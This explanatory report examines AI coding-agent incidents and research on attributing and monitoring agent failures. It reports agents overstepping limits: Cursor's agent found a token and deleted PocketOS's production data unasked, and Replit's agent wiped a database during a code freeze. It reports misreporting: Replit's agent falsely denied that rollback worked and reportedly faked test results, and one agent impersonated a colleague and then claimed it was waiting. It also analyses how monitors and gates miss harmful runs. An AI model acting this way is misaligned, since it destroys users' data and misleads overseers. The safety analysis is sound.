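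Crane discovered the loss quickly and within ten minutes wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

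Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this happened about 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact. Crane credited Cooper with stepping in as soon as he found out, although Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper.

Crane was wrong to think the recent data was gone for good, but he had strong reasons to think so. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters, and that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

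### What each record could establish

Railway's records can show that the call happened, when it happened and which credential the caller used. Abdelwahab confirms that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that Railway's system ran the deletion immediately. He copies the command from Crane's post, including the shortened volume ID, so Abdelwahab's post doesn't independently confirm the exact wording. But Railway could check the token type and the result for itself.

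A customer would probably learn less from Railway's audit log. According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, each entry records the type of event, the time, the workspace, project and environment, details of the change, and the actor, which can be a user, a Railway staff member or Railway's automated system. Agents have no category of their own, and the listed fields don't include the token. An agent using a developer's token would presumably appear as that developer, as would a thief who had stolen the token.

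These entries also expire after 18 months on Railway's enterprise plan, 30 days on its Pro plan and 48 hours on its cheaper plans. On a cheaper plan, the entry for a deletion on Friday afternoon would have expired by Sunday afternoon, around the time PocketOS got its data back.

The agent's transcript should show how it arrived at the call, including the error that started the detour, the search that turned up the token, and where the agent found the volume's ID. The source of the ID matters a great deal in judging the agent's mistake. If the agent had just listed the volumes and the list marked this one as production, it overlooked a plain warning, but the mistake was much easier to make if the ID came from a settings file labelled "staging". Crane published the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the steps before the call.

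Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. This is a particular problem for his claim that the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch. If the claim came from text the model wrote before the call, it is useful though imperfect evidence of the agent's aim, but it is much weaker if it came from the explanation the model wrote afterwards.

### Why the explanation isn't a memory

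Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, hadn't read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a confession, and much of the press reported it as one.

A model answers a question about its past actions as it answers any other, by generating a plausible continuation of the transcript. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes this point and adds that agents may tell users what they want to hear. The transcript doesn't contain the calculations that produced the deletion request. The software running the model may keep some intermediate results to save time, and the model can draw on these, but nothing ensures that its answer describes them correctly.

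The answer may still be right, because the transcript often contains good clues to the cause. To check whether the confession adds anything to those clues, an investigator could give the transcript, without the confession, to a model that took no part in the run, tell it that the actions were its own, and ask why it took them. If it wrote much the same confession, the original would add little to the transcript. The investigator could also ask the original model ten times, starting from the same saved transcript each time. If it gave several incompatible reasons, they couldn't all be the cause.

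The apology is especially weak evidence. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes its tone to the obsequiousness that agents share with consumer chatbots. Such a model might well apologise to an angry user whatever caused the deletion.

The specific claims are more useful, because other records can test most of them.

| Claim in the agent's explanation | Record that could test it |
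|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's messages in the transcript |
| The agent hadn't read Railway's documentation | Its earlier tool calls, plus the saved prompt in case the documentation was already there |
| Its instructions forbade the deletion | The saved prompt |
| It assumed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning text from before the call, if the harness kept any |

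The agent's claim that it violated every principle it had looks overstated, even without the saved prompt. Crane says the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. But the longest rule it quoted bans destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command. The deletion clearly went against the purpose of that rule, and the agent broke another rule it quoted by guessing. This falls short of violating every principle, so an incident report shouldn't repeat the claim as a finding.

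### The Replit deletion and the rollback

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent had given its user a false answer on a point that he could check. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software industry community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze he had declared, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them.

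This agent probably reached the live data with the access it already had for its normal work and didn't need to look for other credentials. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and one of his first remedies was to separate development databases from production ones.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Asked to score the damage, it gave itself 95 out of 100, but the score wasn't based on any scale. The claim that it panicked is also unsupported, since people often explain their mistakes that way and a model trained on human writing can produce the phrase whatever went wrong.

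The agent's answer about recovery mattered more. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version and that Replit couldn't roll back a database. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but his own post and the engineer Jack Vanlightly both credit the rollback. Fortune also reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

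The false answer about rollback shows how risky it is to rely on an agent's advice straight after it has caused damage. If Lemkin had believed the answer, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The false answer doesn't prove that the agent was also wrong about why it deleted the data. However, AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also records reports that the agent had produced fake data and fabricated test results, which was another reason to check what it told him.

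A rollback can also destroy evidence. According to a description of the feature quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers "AI conversation context" as well as database changes. An owner who restores the data immediately could therefore lose part of the transcript that explains the deletion, so it is safer to export the transcript first.

### What could have saved the data

Logs were of limited use for protecting PocketOS's data. Even an instant alert would have reached Crane after the deletion had begun, and he could hardly have stopped it within nine seconds. A log could still help Railway choose what to restore, because the volume's ID identifies the lost data and the time of the call shows when it was last intact.

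A delayed delete would have helped far more. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had published a simplified version of the code, which schedules a deletion for later by default. The agent used an older route that skipped this delay. With the delay, Crane could probably have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon. But the safeguard works only if someone notices the deletion in time, and the 48 hours would have run out if nobody had looked at the system until Monday.

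A recent backup stored elsewhere would have survived the deletion, however late anyone noticed it. Railway's ordinary volume backups offered no such protection, because wiping a volume deletes them all, as Railway's documentation stated by February 2026. With a separate nightly copy, PocketOS could have restored everything except, at most, the last day's changes, without waiting for Railway. Backups don't always save everything, though. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and wiped it, and backups recovered only part of the data. The headline quotes the agent's message: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

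It is less clear that a narrower token would have helped. Crane complained that Railway's customers couldn't limit a token by operation, environment or resource, but he was wrong about environments. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens limited to one environment of one project, so a staging token should have failed against a production volume. Abdelwahab concludes that the right scope existed but that Railway's screen didn't make the choice obvious.

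But Crane seems to have been right about operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum from about August 2026, the pinned answer is that Railway has no read-only tokens. Crane had made his token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a production token, which might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. To rule that out, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only change domains.

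### Blame and repairs

Crane blamed both vendors. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but he argued that rules in a prompt are only advice to the model, so the systems that carry out its commands have to enforce the limits. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on Railway. Cooper said in a statement to ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked the delay. Leib reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic replied to his requests for comment.

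Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that some people blamed Crane himself. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied to sungkhum that customers should be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". This is fair up to a point, but Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The API log can't show whether he should have known. A screenshot of the token page as he saw it would be better evidence.

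Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Besides separating the databases, Replit improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and delayed the deletion of backups. Railway (2026) attributes the change to the incident in its changelog of 1 May. The delay gives customers time, but the backups still depend on the volume. As of October 2026, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups and that only an off-site export survives the deletion of a volume or project.

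Railway also steers agents towards its MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools. Users choose which projects an agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk, which removes the kind of forgotten key that PocketOS's agent found. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he writes that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The pinned answer on Railway's forum also recommends telling the agent to ask permission before any destructive operation, but by Crane's account, PocketOS's agent already had such instructions.

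## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

At PocketOS, one agent found the token and sent the request that deleted the data. When several agents share a job, the agent that causes the damage may be acting on a mistake it received from another. An investigator who stops at the harmful action may then fix the wrong agent.

### How an error travels

Suppose a company asks three agents for a script that bills its customers for parcel delivery at the carrier's 2026 rate.

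| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the 2026 rate per kilogram |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens a price list with £4.20 for 2025 and £4.80 for 2026 |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports "The rate is £4.20" |
| 4 | Coder | Writes a script that charges £4.20 |
| 5 | Coder | Runs a test that also assumes £4.20, and the test passes |
| 6 | Planner | Approves the script |

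The coder's script undercharges every customer by 60p a kilogram, but the coder only used the number it was given. The researcher introduced the error at step 3 by misreading the price list. If the planner had asked for the 2025 rate by mistake, steps 2 to 6 would look the same in the log, but the planner would be at fault.

Errors tend to occur early in a run, long before the failure appears. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude, a language model, to trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could measure position in steps, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared two-thirds of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, as the price list does here, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven.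 These figures are rough because nobody has yet checked a sample of Claude's tracing by hand.

They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only the end of that log would think the agent was stuck because a colleague hadn't replied.

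### The Who&When study

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read a log and identify the agent and step that caused a failure. They built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs on questions that require searching the web, using files and calculating. Of these runs, 126 used agent teams assembled by an algorithm and lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 used Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

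The study defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. In the billing example, correcting the number at either step 3 or step 4 would have prevented the failure, so the decisive error is the researcher's misreading at step 3.

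Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs and, where necessary, revisiting the websites the agents had used. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake until one step was left. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, and over runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

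| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's headline figures, 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than guessing when naming the step. On the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

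The verdicts were more useful when combined across failures. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. That result could help a developer choose which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help someone investigating a single incident.

Some of the human labels are also open to dispute. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all 184 logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Those labels may still be correct where an earlier mistake had already made failure inevitable, but the annotators could not blame the harness because they had to choose from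 a list of agents.

### Better scores in 2026

The best results on Who&When have since improved a great deal. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. The model then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each one got its information and what later steps did with it. It chooses the decisive error only after this tracing.

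In one run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, and an assistant compared it with a second ranking at step 16. The number of films on both lists, reported at step 19, was five instead of the correct six. The assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the ranking from step 12. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, matching the human label.

With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the runs and the right step in 52.7%. Deng and colleagues also reran the three 2025 methods on GLM-5.2, and the best of them, repeated halving, found the right step in 31.5% of the runs. So most of DeFA's improvement over that method came from tracing dependencies rather than from the newer model. The comparison with the 2025 averages is less exact, because Deng and colleagues pooled all 184 runs, which gives short runs more weight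 than they had in those averages.

Scores are far higher on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but high scores are also easier to get on it. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed because of the error. The resulting labels are more reliable than an expert's opinion because the makers know where they put each error. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% on all 6,257 text runs with a simple program that ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded the dataset's single-agent runs from its tests because methods already solve nearly all of them.

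The same simple program, retrained on failures that arose naturally, found only 27.1% of the decisive steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain much of the gap. They examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro and found that a program reading each step in isolation could pick out the injected error in 95% to 100% of cases, because the injected steps were worded differently. In one of the systems, the agent's reasoning text also stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs.

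Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the score of GPT-4.1, which had no such training, fell by about four. The trained models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which doesn't help locate the error in a real incident.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder and more realistic test. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 natural failures from three agent systems and includes the full input to each step. Who&When recorded only what the agents wrote, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from those logs.

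An agent that searched the complete records found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 19% when the inputs were removed and 17% when the description of the system was removed too. In the billing example, a log without inputs would omit the price list, so nobody could tell whether the researcher had misread a correct page or accurately copied an incorrect one.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, that agent is responsible. If the planner's instructions had included checking every figure against its source, the decisive step in the billing run would be step 6 under TraceElephant's definition but still step 3 under Who&When's. A company repairing the system might want to fix both. Even with a single written definition, Chen's annotators agreed only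 moderately on the step before they discussed it. They scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Testing a cause by replay

The definition of a decisive error refers to a run that never happened, which counterfactual replay tries to produce. The investigator restores the system's saved state from just before the suspect step, replaces that step with a corrected one, and lets the agents continue. They also rerun the original step unchanged, because some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without the correction. If s₁ is the success rate with the correction and s₀ is the rate without it, the estimated effect of the correction is s₁ − s₀.

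A single rerun is weak evidence about either rate. A language model usually chooses each word with some randomness, so the coder might write a different script the second time, or the planner might notice the wrong rate. The model provider may also have updated the model since the incident, and outside services change too. If the carrier has taken its 2025 prices off the page, a rerun of step 2 will probably succeed whatever the investigator corrects.

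Replaying recorded replies from outside services solves part of the last problem, but a corrected run may make a request that the original never made, so no recorded reply exists. The replay also needs an isolated copy of the system. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that restored agents can repeat completed actions, including payments.

Suppose the investigator replays the billing run from step 3, with the original £4.20 and with the corrected £4.80. The last column of the table shows how often a gap at least this large in favour of the correction would appear if chance alone had divided the successes between the two groups.

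| Reruns of each version | Successes with £4.20 | Successes with £4.80 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 26% |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 1% |

One rerun of each version is weak evidence, even though the original fails and the corrected version succeeds. If the correction had no effect, a single success in two runs would still fall on the corrected side half the time. The second and third rows have the same success rates, 40% for the original and 80% for the corrected version, but chance is an unlikely explanation only in the third row, which has 20 reruns of each version. The agents recovered from the original mistake in eight of those 20 runs, so it didn't always cause a failure.

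A large effect doesn't show which agent was responsible. Replacing £4.20 with £4.80 at step 4 would prevent the failure in just as many runs, even though the coder had no way to determine the correct figure. Replay can show that changing a step would have prevented the failure, but attributing the failure to the earliest such step is a convention.

In practice, replay has improved accuracy only modestly so far, and it can only test steps already identified as possible causes. Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun the system to test such steps. When the agent also had the correct answer to the original task, replay raised its step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures traced to the correct step. Without the answer, replay raised accuracy from 26.1% to 27.6%.

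### Recording what happens between steps

DeFA has to infer from the text which earlier information each step used. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness record this instead. It identifies eight ways the harness moves information between the model's prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. Ordinary logs cover prompts and tool calls but usually leave out what was lost or altered during these transfers.

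One such transfer is context compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long prompt with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the summaries kept an average of 17% of the limits users had set. Memory consolidation, which merges notes from earlier sessions into a smaller set, can keep a claim but drop the restrictions on how the agent may use it. In another study they cite, this happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model.

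Either fault can cause the wrong agent to be blamed. If a summary had dropped the words "2026 rate" from the researcher's prompt, the researcher would have seen two prices and had no reason to prefer one. A log of messages and tool calls would still show that the planner asked for the right year and the researcher gave the price for the wrong one.

In this design, the harness writes a hash-chained record at every transfer. Each record gives the input and output, where each piece came from, how far the system should trust it, and who authorised any action. Before compaction, the harness also lists the user's restrictions, and afterwards it checks which remain in the summary. Simple string matching can check names and numbers, but checking a reworded restriction requires a model. At consolidation, the record links each merged note to its sources and keeps the limits on its use. An investigator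 can then trace a forbidden action back to a stored memory, and that memory back to the web page it came from.

A prototype was tested on 240 runs, half of them harmless. The other half contained six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs for each kind. These faults included lost restrictions, merged memories that had lost their limits, and approvals that an agent used twice.

| Records kept | Faults detected | False alarms | Right step found |
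|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full system relied heavily on the links between inputs and outputs. Without them, it found the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. The simple checks were fast, taking a median of 82 microseconds for compaction and no more than about 22 for any other transfer. Records averaged 524 bytes. Checks that need a model require an extra model call.

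These results show that the records contain the right information for the kinds of faults the developers had in mind. Because the same two people chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, the results don't show how the system would perform on other faults. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the harness, and its developers acknowledge that activity outside the logged channels remains a problem.

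Their list of transfers also helps with replay because it includes rollback, when the harness restores an earlier state. The server running the model can keep intermediate results from steps that the rollback was supposed to erase. In a study they cite, these leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the stored results corrected all 25. An investigator who restores only the files and the transcript may therefore be testing a run that the rolled-back steps still affect.

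### Choosing which events a model should examine

The methods described so far start from a known failure. Discovering failures requires examining runs that may be normal, and having a language model read every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) therefore first checks each action the agent is about to take against fixed rules. A rule can match a single event, such as a type of shell command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a model examines the action and the steps that led to it, and can have the action blocked before it runs.

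The researchers used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to audit the actions and to revise the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. They accepted a revision only if it raised the score

J = d − f − 0.1 × C/C₀,

where d is the share of harmful runs detected, f is the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm, C is the cost in tokens and C₀ is the cost at the start.

They then tested the result on 149 saved runs of agents doing simulated office work, 81 of them harmful. None of the test tasks had been used in the tuning.

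| Configuration | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and missed seven more harmful runs. False alarms fell from eight runs to four, but these counts are so small that the true rate is uncertain. On a separate validation set of 33 harmless runs, the gate raised eight false alarms (24.2%).

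The detection rate needs similar caution because the researchers counted an alarm whenever the auditing model's provider refused to process a request over harmful content in the log. Of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned gate detected, 14 were detected only because of a refusal. Without those, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible policy for an operator, but the provider could change its filter at any time, which would change the detection rate.

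The test runs were also relatively clear cases, because the researchers kept only those where an automatic check of the outcome agreed with a model's judgement of the run, and dropped those where an agent tried something harmful and failed. In two smaller simulations, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs, the gate caught every attack, raised no false alarms and cut token use by more than 80%.

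### When one run in a thousand is harmful

In its main test, the gate raised 63 alarms, of which 59 (94%) were real. More than half of the runs in that test were harmful, so a company whose agents mostly do ordinary work would see a much lower share of real alarms.

Let π be the share of runs that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

P(harmful | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

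Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 runs are harmful. If the gate performs as it did in the test, it catches about 73 of them and raises about 5,894 false alarms (5.9% of the 99,900 harmless runs).

| Rates taken from | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned gate, test runs | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% |
| Tuned gate, validation runs | 78 | 24,176 | 0.3% |
| Model examines every action, test runs | 82 | 11,788 | 0.7% |

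At the test rates, about one alarm in 82 is real. If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would pay for nearly 500 hours to find 73 harmful runs and still miss another 27. The false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 73% to 100% would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.2% to 1.7%, whereas halving the false alarms would roughly double it.

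Attribution methods can't easily distinguish real alarms from false ones. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed and sets no limit on false alarms. A method that always names a guilty agent will wrongly blame one in any of the 5,894 harmless runs.

For half its alarms to be real at its current detection rate, the gate could raise only about seven false alarms per 10,000 harmless runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets that limit would take about 4,100 harmless runs without a false alarm. The gate's main test had 68 harmless runs. Shah and Kathrotia saw no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but their monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be 2.5%. At that rate, fewer than 4% of a company's alarms would be real.

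## Designs that limit the damage a faulty agent can do

Monitors miss some harmful runs, and an analyst may take hours to reach the alarm that matters. A faulty agent keeps working in the meantime, and how much damage it does depends on the design of the system around it. Researchers have studied this by putting a faulty agent into a team.

### Teams with a faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six agent teams on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging the quality of text. They introduced faults in two ways, without warning the other agents. AutoTransform rewrites one agent's role description so that the agent does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject instead changes an agent's messages on their way to the others, by default replacing a fifth of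 the lines or sentences in each one.

| Structure | How messages travel | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way along a chain, such as from a coder to a tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Both ways between agents of equal rank | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Both ways between workers, with another agent above them | 5.5% |

The researchers credit the hierarchical result to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each structure had only two teams, and one linear team and one flat team did only programming, where faults did the most harm. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams without explaining the difference. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

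A faulty manager did more harm than a faulty worker. MetaGPT, a team of agents that imitates a software company, scored 26.8 out of 100 on programming with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The Challenger is an instruction to every agent to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

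| Defence | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the team recovered 96% of the loss from AutoTransform and 93% of the loss from AutoInject. Nobody adapted the faults to get past the defences, so a determined attacker might do more damage. The Inspector also adds a risk, because an attacker who took it over could rewrite every message in the team. The harness should log each message before and after inspection, because keeping only the corrected version would erase the evidence against the faulty agent.

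### A second route for the evidence

A newer experiment seems to contradict these results. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 15,882 faults to messages between agents on 100 tasks. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, out of date, incomplete or altered. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, compared with 3.3% for the linear team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

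The contradiction comes mostly from the teams' names. In this experiment, the hierarchical team is one supervisor and one worker, so the worker's findings have a single route to the final decision. The flat team is a chain with an extra link that sends the worker's findings straight to the deciding agent.

That link carries a copy from before the point where the researchers introduced most of the faults, so the flat team's advantage is partly a result of the test's design. When they blocked the message from the worker to the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the linear team's, but the gap was less than one point when the fault came before the two routes split. In a smaller test where the fault affected both routes, the flat team failed in all 18 runs.

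In both experiments, teams did better when the deciding agent got its evidence from more than one place. Changing the model helped much less. In a matched comparison, it rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while a second route for evidence rescued 19% to 27%.

Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived in a valid format but with some of its content missing. In one small test, the flat team completed every task, but an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of the runs. A log of final results would miss these faults, so the harness has to record what each message contained and which required fields were missing.

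Teams can also avoid depending on any one agent. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, in which agents post their findings to a shared store and never wait for each other. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% on a research task with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step, returning only error messages. That failure resembles a crash more than a subversion.

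*ResMAS* (2026) found that teams coped better with random failures as the number of agents and links grew. But extra links can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent of a team and modelled its spread. In that model, an agent that receives the error from several others is more likely to adopt it.

Operators can run similar tests on their own systems. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that introduces faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, and records matching traces of runs with and without the faults. Users have to compare the traces themselves.

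### Calculating the loss

A simple calculation helps to compare designs. Let R be the agent's reach, counted here as the number of records it could damage with the access it holds, and let r be the number it damages per minute. If detection takes t_detect minutes and stopping the agent takes another t_contain, the loss is

L = min(R, r × (t_detect + t_contain)).

Suppose a faulty agent overwrites 50 customer records a minute. The company takes 20 minutes to notice and 10 more to stop the agent, so it loses 50 × 30 = 1,500 records. If the agent could change only 200 records, the company would lose 200.

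| Design | Reach | Records per minute | Minutes until the agent stops | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100,000 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Cap of 200 records | 200 | 50 | 30 | 200 |
| Cap of 200, detection in 10 minutes | 200 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Rate limit of 5 a minute | 100,000 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Automatic stop after 2 minutes | 100,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 |

With the cap, the agent does all its damage in the first four minutes, so halving the time to detection saves no records. The log is still useful afterwards for identifying which 200 records to restore, but only if it lists the record numbers. If an entry records only that the agent updated 200 customers, the company has to compare all 100,000 records with a backup.

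The formula assumes that the agent works at a steady rate and that its reach stays the same. The PocketOS agent broke both assumptions by finding a token and then deleting a whole volume with one request. A cap also has to apply to the whole task, because ten sub-agents with a cap of 200 each have a combined reach of 2,000. If the agent copies records to an outsider, nobody can make them secret again, and the company can only use the log to find out whose data leaked.

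### Reducing an agent's reach

An agent's reach depends first on its credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and granting further authority only when a particular action requires it. In this design, the agent's program first proves its identity, then gets a second, short-lived credential only after the system has checked the user, the company's policy and the requested action.

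A thief who copies the second credential can do little with it, and only for a short time. The log also records each credential's purpose and expiry. If someone later tries to use an expired credential from another machine, the refused attempt suggests that the credential was copied. Hostile text in a document wouldn't normally cause such an attempt.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues apply this to the tools the agent can see, the arguments it can pass to them, the amount of data the tools return, and the authority it can hand to a sub-agent. In the poisoned proposal case, the reader agent needed to open one document and return a summary. Without permission to upload files, it could still have tried to follow the hidden sentence, but the upload would have failed.

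The refusal would also have been a good early warning. An agent that summarises proposals has no reason to upload a customer list, so a refused upload is much stronger evidence of a problem than an unusual action within its permissions. Systems that block such calls without logging them lose this evidence.

An isolated workspace gives each agent its own copy of the files it needs and limits its access to the network and the rest of the machine. Comparing the workspace before and after a run shows every file that differs, including files changed by scripts the harness didn't track. If no other agent can write there, the changes are also easy to attribute to that agent. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a sandbox can stop an agent from wiping the machine, but it can't determine whether an email was part of the user's task.

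### Limits, stops and approvals

Limits on rate and spending give people more time to react. An operator might allow a payments agent ten transfers an hour and £1,000 a day. If each log entry includes the running total, an investigator can see how close the agent came to its limit and when its behaviour changed.

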